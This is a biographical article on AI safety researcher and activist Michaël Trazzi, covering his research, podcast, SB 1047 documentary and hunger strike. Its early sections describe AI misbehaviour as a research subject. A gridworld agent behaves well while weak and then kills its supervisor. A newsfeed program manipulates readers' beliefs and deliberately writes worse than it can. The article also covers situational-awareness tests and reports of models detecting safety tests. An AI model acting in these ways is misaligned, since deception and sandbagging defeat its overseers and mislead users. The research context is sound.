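# Michaël Trazzi: from AI safety research to podcasting and activism

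## Studies in Paris and early research on AI safety

Michaël Trazzi is a French former AI safety researcher. As a student in Paris, he wrote about how a machine might deceive the people in charge of it. He then became a podcaster and hosts The Inside View, which is about the risks of AI. He later made a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, before organising protests against the race to build more powerful AI. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside the London office of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and in 2026 he organised marches under the name Stop the AI Race.

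AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of the field concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People usually had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Trazzi (2025) defines in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* as AI that can perform any economically valuable task a human can.

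Nobody had such a system in 2018, so researchers worked with arguments, some mathematics and very small simulations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the known problems, ideas for safer designs and forecasts of when AGI might arrive. In a typical problem, engineers train a program to collect reward, which is a number. Because the program collects nothing while it is switched off, it might, in theory, learn to stop people from switching it off. DeepMind (2017) tested for this in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares on which a simple program moves.

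Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), described a more troubling version of this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In what he called the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. If that can happen, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that a system is safe, because a hostile system would behave as well as a friendly one. Trazzi returned to this idea repeatedly in his early research. The idea was speculative then, and he has since described the AI systems of 2019 as neither lying nor deceiving.

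### Paris

In 2025, Trazzi said he had studied computer science and artificial intelligence in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety. That fits what he was doing at the time. By December 2018, his public code repositories included a collection of resources for people trying to get into the field.

Trazzi was a student at Sorbonne Université in August 2018, when a paper he published listed him there with a student e-mail address. His degree is less clear, because neither his own essay nor Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) names one. He labelled one of his repositories, a tool for building a cryptocurrency portfolio, as a master's project, which puts him at that level by the end of 2018.

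Some of Trazzi's technical work from this period was unrelated to AI safety. He and Hamdani worked on meta-reinforcement learning in *two step task*, a code project supervised by Olivier Sigaud. A reinforcement learning program improves at a task by trial, error and reward. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it on many variants of a task so that it can learn a new variant quickly. In an article for FloydHub, Trazzi explained the idea with a pair of levers that pay out at different rates. After practicing on many such pairs, the program soon finds the better lever in a new pair. For the article, he rebuilt two simulations that Wang and colleagues had published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2018.

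### A treacherous turn in a video game

In July 2018 Trazzi published *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, a forum post with working code for Gym, OpenAI's free toolkit for building reinforcement learning environments. The environment was based on a story that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had proposed in 2016 as a way to discuss the treacherous turn without loaded words, using characters from the Nintendo game *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*. Trazzi noted that the program never actually killed its supervisor in earlier simulations of treacherous turns, so he built one in which it did.

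The program controls Link, whose job is to collect hearts. He can get one by pushing a crystal into a hole, as his supervisor, the Shopkeeper, wants, or by using the Heart-Machine, which gives out hearts directly but only once the Shopkeeper is dead. Each run lasts 200 time steps. For the first 100, Link has an ordinary bow that kills the Shopkeeper half the time. For the last 100, he has a "bow of light" that never fails, which represents an AI's sudden gain in capability. The map resets whenever Link gets a heart.

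| What Link does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up a heart | +1 |
| Shoots at nothing, or walks off the map | −1 |
| Shoots the Shopkeeper, who survives | −10 |
| Tries the Heart-Machine while the Shopkeeper is alive | −100 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

With the ordinary bow, Link fails once on average before he kills the Shopkeeper, so he loses about 10 points in penalties to get a heart worth 1 point. With the bow of light, he loses only a tenth of a point.

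Trazzi trained the program with tabular Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Over the first 1,000 runs, the program learned the crystal trick and gradually discovered that it could kill the Shopkeeper. After 2,000 runs, it had settled into pushing the crystal for the first 100 steps and then, once the new bow arrived, killing the Shopkeeper every time and going to the machine.

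Trazzi was modest about how much this showed. The program could observe whether it had the bow of light, and the rewards penalised early attacks, so it learned one behaviour for each case. It had no model of its supervisor and did not conceal anything. A commenter went further, arguing that this was not really a treacherous turn, because the program had to misbehave repeatedly to learn when misbehaving would be rewarded. A truly treacherous system, the commenter argued, would work that out before doing anything alarming. Trazzi agreed, and replied that such a system would need to have already learned about supervisors, perhaps by reading about them, which was beyond what he could build.

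The commenter was right, and the point matters, because anybody watching those first 2,000 runs would have seen Link shooting at the Shopkeeper. The experiment still supports a smaller claim, that a program can behave well while weak and badly once strong without malice or much intelligence, as long as its reward makes this the best policy. The environment got some later use. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Trazzi's method to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table.

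### Artificial stupidity

A month later, Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a way to prevent the problem. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), they argued that designers should deliberately hold an AGI to human limits. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its makers have added limitations so that it matches human performance. Programmers were already doing this for other reasons. Chatbots made typing errors to seem human, video game enemies missed their first shot to give the player a chance, and Google's telephone assistant said "uh" while booking an appointment.

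They work out the storage limit most fully. They estimate that the brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses in all. At one bit per synapse, they put the brain's capacity at 10^15 bits at most. They calculate that this much disk space would cost no more than $50,000 at the 2017 rate of five cents a gigabyte. (This seems to mix up bits and bytes, since 10^15 bits is 125,000 gigabytes, which would cost about $6,250.) On either figure, that much storage is cheap, and a cap set there would hardly restrain a well-funded laboratory.

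Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore set a much lower practical target of 10^7 bits, which Alan Turing had guessed in 1950 might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. They call anything above 10 Gb unsafe, because the compressed English text of Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb and a machine that stored it permanently would have all human knowledge to hand. The limit is clearly rough, since it is below the size of Wikipedia. They also consider the objection that a human eye may take in as much as 576 Mb at a glance, and answer that a picture of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to recognise George W. Bush.

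Other proposed limits are also modelled on human ones. Human working memory holds around seven items, so the AGI's short-term memory should hold only two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory. The AGI should also take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, as people do, and should not be able to rewrite its own code. The strangest suggestion is to give it human cognitive biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, would supposedly stop it from planning a successful takeover. The spotlight effect, the feeling that everyone is watching, would supposedly make it behave the same whether or not anyone was. A separate proposal, aimed at the treacherous turn, is to record the AGI's internal processes in logs it cannot erase.

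Choosing where to set the limits is difficult. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that evolution did not necessarily make the brain efficient, so a better-designed machine could outthink a person with fewer operations per second. A cap at the human level may therefore be too loose. They also concede that a machine under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent, in which case the cap is too tight. Finding the right setting would require fully specifying the limits of human thought, which they argue is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in any conversation.

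Their answer to one other danger, that the AGI might talk somebody into changing its code, is weak. They say it wouldn't succeed because it would be no cleverer than a human, but people often talk each other into foolish things.

They acknowledge further limitations. The design assumes that the first AGI will be a neural network imitating the brain. A ban on self-modification may clash with corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system after it is built. The design also could not serve as a step towards a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) treats artificial stupidity as one of the paradigms of AI safety. Trazzi later returned to limits on computing power as a way to enforce a pause in AI development.

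### Oxford and the manipulative newsfeed

After Paris, Trazzi says, he worked as an AI safety researcher at FHI. Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, and it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* how AI became one of its main subjects. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011.

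Trazzi's role at FHI is unclear. According to his essay, he worked at the institute; according to an earlier Business Insider report, he studied AI safety there. Both accounts come from conversations with him, so they depend on his word. Neither gives dates, names a supervisor or makes clear whether he held a paid post. They could both be true, because FHI researchers took on junior collaborators for short periods. In *AI Safety Research Project Ideas*, Evans and Armstrong invited students, postdocs and summer fellows to work with them for two to six months. Trazzi may have joined in a similar way, but that is a guess.

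His collaboration with Armstrong is better documented. In July 2019 the two published a thought experiment about a newsfeed in response to an argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had doubted the treacherous turn because he thought a web of lies soon gets complicated, so a limited system would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them. Others turned this into a prediction called the "sordid stumble", which holds that a badly motivated AI will start with clumsy lies and be caught by its makers before it becomes good enough at deception to fool anyone.

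Trazzi and Armstrong replied that a system can manipulate people from its first day without ever attempting a lie. In their example, a company that picks the news for billions of people is accused of bias. It promises to show only unbiased stories, and trains a program on readers' labels, "biased" or "unbiased". But the labels only measure how unbiased a story *seems* to a reader who has biases of their own. Trazzi and Armstrong write *b*(*s*; θ) for the bias score that a reader *h* with beliefs θ gives a story *s*. The program picks stories to minimize the total of these scores over all readers and over a period of days, perhaps a month. The period matters because a story shown today can change the beliefs with which a reader judges tomorrow's.

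The program then finds some readers who are easy to please, because one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty others shown with it look fair to them. It also learns that certain stories shift a reader's beliefs a long way. It learns to use those stories to move particular kinds of reader towards the beliefs of the easy group and, with enough data, to do this for everybody. All of this can happen as the program gets better at what it was already doing, without a leap of insight or anything like an intention to deceive.

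Trazzi and Armstrong add a second case, in which a program learns to hide its abilities. The company has secretly been using AI to write news summaries. When whistleblowers reveal this, readers are furious at having been tricked. Clumsier, more obviously artificial summaries now get better feedback, so the program learns to write worse than it can.

In the newsfeed, there is no moment when an AI first conceives of deception, which also undercuts something Trazzi had written a year earlier. The artificial stupidity paper followed Bostrom in supposing that such a moment exists and gives a supervisor with good logs a last chance to spot the deception.

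One of the readers who objected accepted the conclusion but thought the example would not persuade sceptics, because the company could easily fix the problem by training the program to recognise bias from a fixed set of labelled articles, instead of rewarding it for every "unbiased" label it collects. That is a fair complaint about this newsfeed, though many real products are optimised for their users' reactions. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes later research that supports the concern, in which tuning language models to win attention, sales or votes affected their alignment with social values.

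Another reader suggested testing the AI in a simulated world of gullible toy people to see whether it manipulates them. The AI would then have to either reveal its manipulation or hold back on purpose, which is the treacherous turn that the newsfeed was supposed to do without. The test works only if the AI cannot tell the toy world from the real one or does not act on the difference. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page, OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

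## The Inside View podcast and the SB 1047 documentary

Trazzi launched *The Inside View* in 2021. The name comes from forecasting, where taking an inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand, such as estimating how long a film will take to make by adding up the tasks. An outside view is based instead on how similar cases turned out, such as how long other films took. Trazzi wanted people to use the podcast to explain their inside views on existential risk from AI.

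Castbox lists 52 episodes of *The Inside View*. In his notes to the podcast, Trazzi explained that he sometimes invited people he disagreed with, to get people in AI talking to each other more. Irina Rish, a professor in Montreal, did not want to slow AI down. Christoph Schuhmann, who co-founded the group behind a huge public collection of training images, thought regulating image generators and similar tools would be futile. Breandan Considine, a doctoral student, surprised Trazzi by talking for two hours. The camera battery ran out, so Trazzi filled some of the gaps with AI-generated footage, with Considine's consent.

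In June 2021 Trazzi interviewed Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about what happens after somebody builds the first very powerful AI. Many researchers thought this depended on how fast AI progressed. If the first system pulled ahead quickly, its makers would get one chance to align it, or make its aims match what people want. If progress was slower, there would be many competing systems and perhaps time to correct mistakes. Hubinger thought the speed hardly mattered, because he expected later systems to be near copies of the first, and so to be misaligned if it was. Training a model would cost far more than running it, so most people would use one that somebody else had trained. A government willing to spend 1% of GDP to train its own would stick to a method that had already worked.

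Trazzi objected that companies might stop publishing their methods, making them harder for rivals to copy. Hubinger replied that a general idea gets out as soon as one employee leaves. Trazzi also wondered whether a rival might copy the system without the alignment, to beat a first AI that was too well behaved to fight back. Hubinger doubted that anyone could separate the two, and thought nobody would risk a trillion dollars on an AI that might not do what they wanted. Trazzi pointed out that an AI that does exactly what one government wants could still be a disaster for other countries. The exchange is good, though hard for a newcomer to follow. Trazzi remarked during it that most of his listeners already knew about alignment.

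In 2022, Trazzi talked with Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, about whether to slow AI down. He later protested in the street to demand a slowdown. Grace argues in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2022), a set of excerpts from the episode, that AI is not obviously an arms race. In the simplest kind of arms race, each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other side does, but that stops being true if the winner is also destroyed.

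Grace had also just surveyed AI researchers, writing to half the authors at two big machine learning conferences. Many of those working to make AI more capable put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. But only about 15% of the people she contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Grace herself put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 7%, and her main hope was that the AI safety community was simply wrong. She later recalled betting Trazzi $1,000 to his $100 that AI wouldn't make blogging far more efficient within two years. ChatGPT came out a few months later, but the terms of the bet were so loose that it would be hard to say who won.

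Owain Evans, who appeared on the podcast in August 2024, had been testing language models for situational awareness, by which he meant a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Claude 3 Opus guessed from the questions that it might be in a study of self-awareness. Evans said a very high score on his test would suggest that a model had some of the skills needed to deceive people, such as working out when they are watching. In his 2018 gridworld, Trazzi had given the program the equivalent knowledge directly, by letting it see which bow it held.

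Evans and Trazzi also discussed experiments in which models combined facts from separate training documents. Each document gave one pair of numbers, such as an input and output of the function 3*x* + 1, and the trained model could then state the function. The worry is that a model could still infer dangerous information even if a developer deleted every passage containing it from the training data. Evans had asked alignment researchers beforehand whether the models would succeed, and for most of the results they had said no. Another podcast re-aired the interview as *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*.

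Trazzi ran the show on donations, partly through Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects. His Manifund transactions show about $13,800 in donations towards a plan for 52 podcasts and explainers. For part of May and June 2024 he uploaded daily, and he made 23 videos, including eight walkthroughs of research papers. For another series he talked to an AI therapist every day for a week. He then went to San Francisco to record more interviews during the last weeks of the fight over SB 1047, a California bill.

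### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill in February 2024. Goldman (2024) described its terms as of that July in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. It covered only companies that spent more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. They would have had to test and monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, such as creating weapons of mass destruction or attacking critical infrastructure. They would also have had to report safety incidents, undergo yearly audits and certify their compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Wiener insisted that the state could sue only if a developer neglected this work and a catastrophe then happened.

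The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it. Equally prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and much of the technology industry. They said the law should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. They argued that developers would fear liability for whatever their customers did, and that this would hurt startups and open-source projects most.

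Legislators amended the bill further before passing it. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had first attacked it as too aggressive, came to think it "toothless" but worth passing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, echoing the industry's warnings that it would stifle the AI boom, as Zeff (2025) reports in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. An AI hacker house threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party", which Trazzi attended.

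### Six weeks and $55,000

By late October Trazzi had filmed 23 interviews and needed money to turn them into a film. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2024) offered to finish the film in ten weeks for $35,000 or in six for $55,000. He later published a frank *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* on Manifund.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One hour | 30 minutes |
| Time to finish | 6 weeks | 27 weeks |
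| Cost | $55,000 | $157,000 |
| Release | 5 December 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| YouTube views | 100,000 in two months | 20,000 by the post-mortem |

The 27 weeks run from the proposal to the release, so they leave out the filming in September and October.

Trazzi raised about $143,000, which left him $14,000 short. Of this, $119,000 came through the film's Manifund page, $20,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and $4,000 came from a grant that Ryan Kidd had made to another of Trazzi's projects. The largest gift on Manifund was $41,162. Swante Scholz gave $23,140 in four gifts on Manifund, and the person who wrote Manifund's appeal for the film gave $10,000.

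Some of the film's problems were bad luck. The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 affected his main editor, and he spent most of April waiting for distributors. The *New York Times* and *Wired* were interested, he says, but the film didn't fit their publication policies. Other problems came from poor planning. His budget left out animation, a composer and two months of an experienced editor's work. In November he rushed out a rough cut for The Curve, an AI conference, with an editor he didn't keep and software he later dropped, so much of that work had to be redone. He could not afford a full team until February, when seven people began working full-time. He later added that the rough cut had helped him hire them, and that people he met at the conference had led him to large donors.

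Trazzi took about 9% of the budget, which he estimated was pay for two of the eight or nine months he worked. The original estimate of six weeks had taken an inside view, relying on the details of the project rather than on how long similar films take, and was much too short. When he assessed someone else's AI documentary on Manifund in 2025, he started with an outside view, comparing its budget with a survey of 74 British documentary makers.

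### His account of the bill's politics

A week after the release, Trazzi published his conclusions in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (2025). He thought the opposition's arguments had spread from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Nancy Pelosi, who took the unusual step of opposing a state bill by a member of her own party. He also pointed to conflicts of interest. Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's startup, and Pelosi had an investment in the chipmaker Nvidia.

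Goldman's reporting confirms that the firm campaigned against the bill and that Li opposed it, but not that one led to the other. Similar wording in several letters is decent evidence that people were reading each other's work, but much weaker evidence about why they agreed. Ng and researchers at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, made related criticisms of their own, and Trazzi himself says that many founders at the veto party were sincerely worried about open-source AI. He agrees that the bill's added liability would have discouraged Meta from giving away its models, but rejects the claim that the bill would have required a kill switch on models already given away.

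Trazzi's most interesting claim is that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, took a middle position on the bill to please both its employees and Amazon, a major investor. He says safety-minded employees wanted the company to support the bill, while Amazon disliked a requirement to check customers' identities. Goldman reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different explanation in June 2024, saying that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. She does not mention Amazon. Both explanations could be true, since a company under pressure from an investor would still need a public argument, but Trazzi's is harder to check. He also traces Elon Musk's support for the bill to Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored it. This claim is better supported, since Goldman independently describes Hendrycks as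 an adviser to Musk's AI company.

### Was the film balanced?

Trazzi had promised a balanced and impartial film that would help both sides understand each other. His October list of interviewees was fairly balanced in numbers, with ten opponents, eight supporters, three people in between and two journalists, but not in interview length. He interviewed all eight supporters, including Wiener and Hendrycks, for one to three hours each. Only four opponents got that long, among them Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer. The other six averaged 15 minutes. Nobody on the list came from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google or OpenAI, so the opponents with the most influence over the result were missing.

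Editing narrowed the film further. Trazzi says he left out some valid criticisms because he had chosen to tell the story of the bill. Leonard Tang, who runs an AI testing company, argued for regulating applications instead of models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to pay for harm even when they had not been careless. Leaving out criticisms was reasonable for a 30-minute film, but it gave up part of what Trazzi had promised. Viewers learn how the bill lost but get less help deciding whether it deserved to. One reader of his essay still thought the bill was "fundamentally the wrong approach".

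Trazzi tested the rough cut at The Curve by polling 21 people before and after the screening. They reported an average gain of 1.4 points in how well they understood the different positions. How much they liked the bill beforehand was only weakly related to whether they would recommend the film. This is mildly encouraging, but the rough cut was 65 minutes long, more than twice the length of the finished film, and the audience had chosen to attend an AI conference. His proposal had suggested the tougher test of asking the interviewees themselves.

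The finished film also got about 100,000 views on X. YouTube viewers watched seven and a half minutes on average, a quarter of the film. An earlier short film that Trazzi made for very little money had reached about 40,000 views. He reports that people at *Wired* and the *New York Times* praised the editing. Austin Chen of Manifund, who disclosed that he had helped pay for the film, called it well done. Trazzi thought he should have spent more time at the start explaining AI safety and regulation to people who had never heard of the bill. He had also hoped to release the film before the next bill appeared, but by May Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, was already before the legislature. Newsom signed it later that year, as Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss in *Scaling Laws*.

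### A clip a day

Trazzi aimed his next project at the people the film had missed. By the summer of 2025 he was posting clips every day on TikTok and YouTube, mostly cut from other people's interviews with well-known figures in AI. In August he asked donors for $2,000 a week to do this full-time, in Manifund's *Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel*. Over the next four weeks he reported five million views, or $1.60 per thousand. Nearly a quarter of them came from one clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The documentary had cost nearly $8 per YouTube view, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a TikTok view may last only a few seconds.

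In *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* (2025), Trazzi argued that AI safety outreach neglected short video. Most of it was aimed at people who watch long YouTube videos, he wrote, so it missed younger people who get their information from TikTok. He was answering donors who had asked what the views were for. One of them, Nathan Metzger, had pointed out that some of the most popular clips barely touched on safety and that none asked viewers to do anything. Trazzi replied that such requests make viewers leave, so TikTok shows the clip to fewer people. He also thought that people rarely take up AI safety the first time they hear of it, and that a clip could be one of several early exposures even if the viewer never clicked on anything.

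This is plausible, but his evidence didn't support it well. He had named Alice Blair, who left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety, as an example of the young talent he hoped to reach. Blair replied that she had never used TikTok and that many of the most driven people avoid it. Trazzi then checked who was watching and was surprised to find mostly people over 24, and even over 34, in rich countries.

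Marcus Abramovitch, another Manifund user, objected to the price. He thought $100,000 a year was far too much for reposting clips, and that students could do it for a quarter of the cost or less. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day finding clips and two or three more editing them. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Abramovitch went on to compare AI safety channels by the viewing time they got for each dollar:

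quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

*Q*a stands for how influential the audience is, *Q*f for how well the video gets an important message across, and *Q*m for how much the judge agrees with that message. Good channels scored between 150 and 300 per dollar, while Trazzi's TikTok scored 18.

Trazzi replied that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time roughly tenfold and counted $24,000 in costs for work that had cost $8,000. With those two corrections, he calculated a score of 389. Abramovitch was willing to fix errors in the data but not to lower the cost, because he thought it should include the value of the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid before the grant. He now put the cost at $26,000. That seems right, since he had also counted other creators' unpaid time. Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs give a score of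 about 120, far better than 18 but still below the good channels.

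## The 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

Trazzi was making short videos about AI when another activist, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco on 1 September 2025. Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard, and left a letter for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the security guard in the lobby. He said he would take only water, vitamins and electrolytes until he got an answer.

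Reichstadter was 45 and had protested before. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. He had also co-founded Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on AGI, but according to Morgan (2026) he left it in August 2025 amid internal disputes.

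Trazzi thought Reichstadter was right to choose Anthropic. In an online comment a few hours before his own fast, he pointed out that the company had employees who worried about safety. Amodei often spoke about the dangers of AI, so he would look inconsistent if he had a striker removed. Trazzi thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting there than at OpenAI. He also expected strikes to spread to other laboratories, and then began one himself outside Google DeepMind.

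On Friday 5 September, Trazzi, then 29, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's headquarters near King's Cross in London. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him within a day or two. Wilkins reports in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that Reichstadter said nobody had coordinated the London protest with his beforehand.

Trazzi's fast lasted about a week. Later news coverage has called it both "week-long" and "multi-week", but "multi-week" fits the protest as a whole, which the other two strikers continued. Business Insider reported that he was on his third day just as Reichstadter finished his first week, which puts the start at 5 September. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that he announced the end on a Thursday, which was 11 September. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop.

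Sheremet was still fasting on 13 September, when Reichstadter coached him by video call on what to take. Reichstadter also told him the story of Abraham, who persuaded God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people, and said they would see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. Sheremet had planned to stay for one to three weeks, but it is unclear exactly when he stopped. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days.

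### What they asked for

Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter each published a statement, using much of the same wording. Each called the situation an emergency and asked staff at the company he was protesting against to do everything in their power to stop the race to AGI. But Reichstadter wanted far more from Anthropic than the other two wanted from DeepMind.

He called on Anthropic to "immediately stop their reckless actions", whatever its competitors did, to repair the harm it had already caused, and to use its resources to end the race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. In his interview with Wilkins on the ninth day, he said that Amodei should either stop work or explain himself to Reichstadter's face.

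Trazzi's announcement, which Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, made a narrower request, for a conditional pause. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise in public that the company would stop developing frontier AI models if every other big AI company agreed to stop too. A frontier model is one at least as capable as the best built so far. Sheremet made the same request in the same words.

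DeepMind would have had to stop only if the other large developers did too. A single company gives up almost nothing by making such a promise, but if every large developer makes it, each has met the others' condition. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the promise publicly, "then you get global coordination around a pause". He did not say how anyone would check that the others had stopped.

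He was also inconsistent about what he wanted stopped. In his written announcement, he asked for a halt to *development*, but in both of his Business Insider pieces he asked Hassabis not to *release* any more frontier models. A company could keep a promise not to release anything while training ever stronger systems for its own use. Trazzi's worst fear was of AI that automates AI research, which would happen inside a laboratory before any release, so only a halt to development would address it.

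Most press coverage left out the condition attached to Trazzi's demand. Business Insider's summary said both men were demanding that AI companies halt development, and the SF Standard's headline described them as "calling for an end to AI". This hurt Trazzi, because his best defence of the strike was that his demand was modest.

### Why September 2025

Trazzi gave his reasons to Business Insider on the fourth day. He thought GPT-5, Claude, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro were approaching AGI, but he did not think the models of the time could directly cause a catastrophe. In his view, the real danger would begin when AI could automate its own research and development. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another, without human oversight. He was terrified of an AI far better than any human at engineering viruses or other weapons.

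He thought AI was more likely than not to reach that stage before 2030. To show how fast AI could advance, he cited "AI 2027", a scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI. It is unclear whether he has since revised the forecast.

The forecast was bold, but Hassabis's own was similar. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). By AGI he meant a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, while the other forecast was about AI automating AI research, which might happen well before AI could do everything else. Still, both men thought something momentous had roughly even odds of happening within a few years, so they disagreed mostly about what a company should do in the meantime.

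Trazzi also saw a mismatch between how serious people said the danger was and how they behaved, and he described the strike as a way of "aligning actions with beliefs". He said he was there partly to support Reichstadter and probably would not have gone to DeepMind without Reichstadter's example.

### The argument with Mikhail Samin

Some people who shared Trazzi's fears criticized the strikes. Mikhail Samin, who also believes that advanced AI will kill everyone by default, wrote that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. He argued that a hunger strike can be powerful if it has a just demand, a wise strategy, supporters, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain. He didn't think these strikes met that standard, and argued that AI companies would not realistically accept such demands just because a few outsiders had stopped eating.

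He also doubted that publicity would help. American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage, he wrote, and people who aren't already worried about AI learn nothing from a fast about why it might be dangerous and may just decide that those who worry are strange. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and had turned to something that felt like action.

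Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he hadn't painted Hassabis as a villain and was asking him only for a public statement. He thought Hassabis could reasonably make one, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Hassabis had, for instance, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Trazzi added that Business Insider had already published two pieces, and that he had given three more interviews in the past day.

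Samin disagreed, answering that a fast makes its target look like a villain whatever the striker says, because that is how a fast applies pressure. He also thought the condition would almost certainly never be met, since the other companies would not agree to stop unless the US government made them. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on the government to make every company stop, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another commenter thought Samin had missed why the request was clever. Because its rivals wouldn't agree, DeepMind could agree and give up almost nothing, and campaigners for a pause would still win a big publicity victory.

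Samin was right that the promise would not have stopped anything by itself. But it could have helped a government that was considering a pause by showing that a leading company was already willing. The two requests also complemented each other, and Trazzi could have made both.

Someone who had talked to Trazzi in person before he started raised a separate objection about leverage, arguing that DeepMind could ignore him if he wasn't willing to die. If he was willing, the critic argued, he would be throwing away a life with which he could do more good, and DeepMind should still ignore him. Trazzi had answered that others might join if he went first, and Sheremet did. But another critic pointed out that recruits add no leverage unless they are willing to die, in which case they are taking a bigger risk than the person who recruited them.

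This is a strong argument against the strike as a threat, because Sheremet had announced that he would leave within three weeks and DeepMind only had to wait. The argument is much weaker against the strike as publicity, which is how several of its defenders saw it, because hunger strikers can get press coverage without being ready to die.

The strike still put Trazzi's health at risk, and he fainted within days of speaking to Samin. He had told Samin that he was watching his health, that medics were nearby and that he thought the strikes were relatively safe, though he was happy to be proved wrong.

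One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, was harsher, and thought Reichstadter's fast looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. The commenter argued that the fast plainly couldn't force Anthropic to do anything and that only people who already agreed with him would notice it. The commenter thought their attention might encourage imitators, and so reported the post to the moderators. Another user replied that people on the forum were too quick to dismiss protest. This user had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but wasn't sure the finding applied to hunger strikes.

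### Press coverage and the response from DeepMind

The strikes drew notice beyond people who were already persuaded, contrary to the prediction. The three protesters, who had chairs and signs, received coverage in Business Insider, Futurism, *The Verge*, *The Telegraph*, *Le Monde* and Sky News.

Samin's worry about the *kind* of attention was better founded. *The Telegraph*'s headline was "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". The article was more useful to the strikers than the headline suggests, because it pointed out that Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both warned of extinction while their companies invested heavily in new models. Murrell (2025), a blogger who read the article, discussed that contradiction in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* but did not adopt the strikers' conclusion. She wrote that experts doubted AI would wipe anyone out, and that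 job losses, surveillance and deepfakes were perhaps better reasons to protest.

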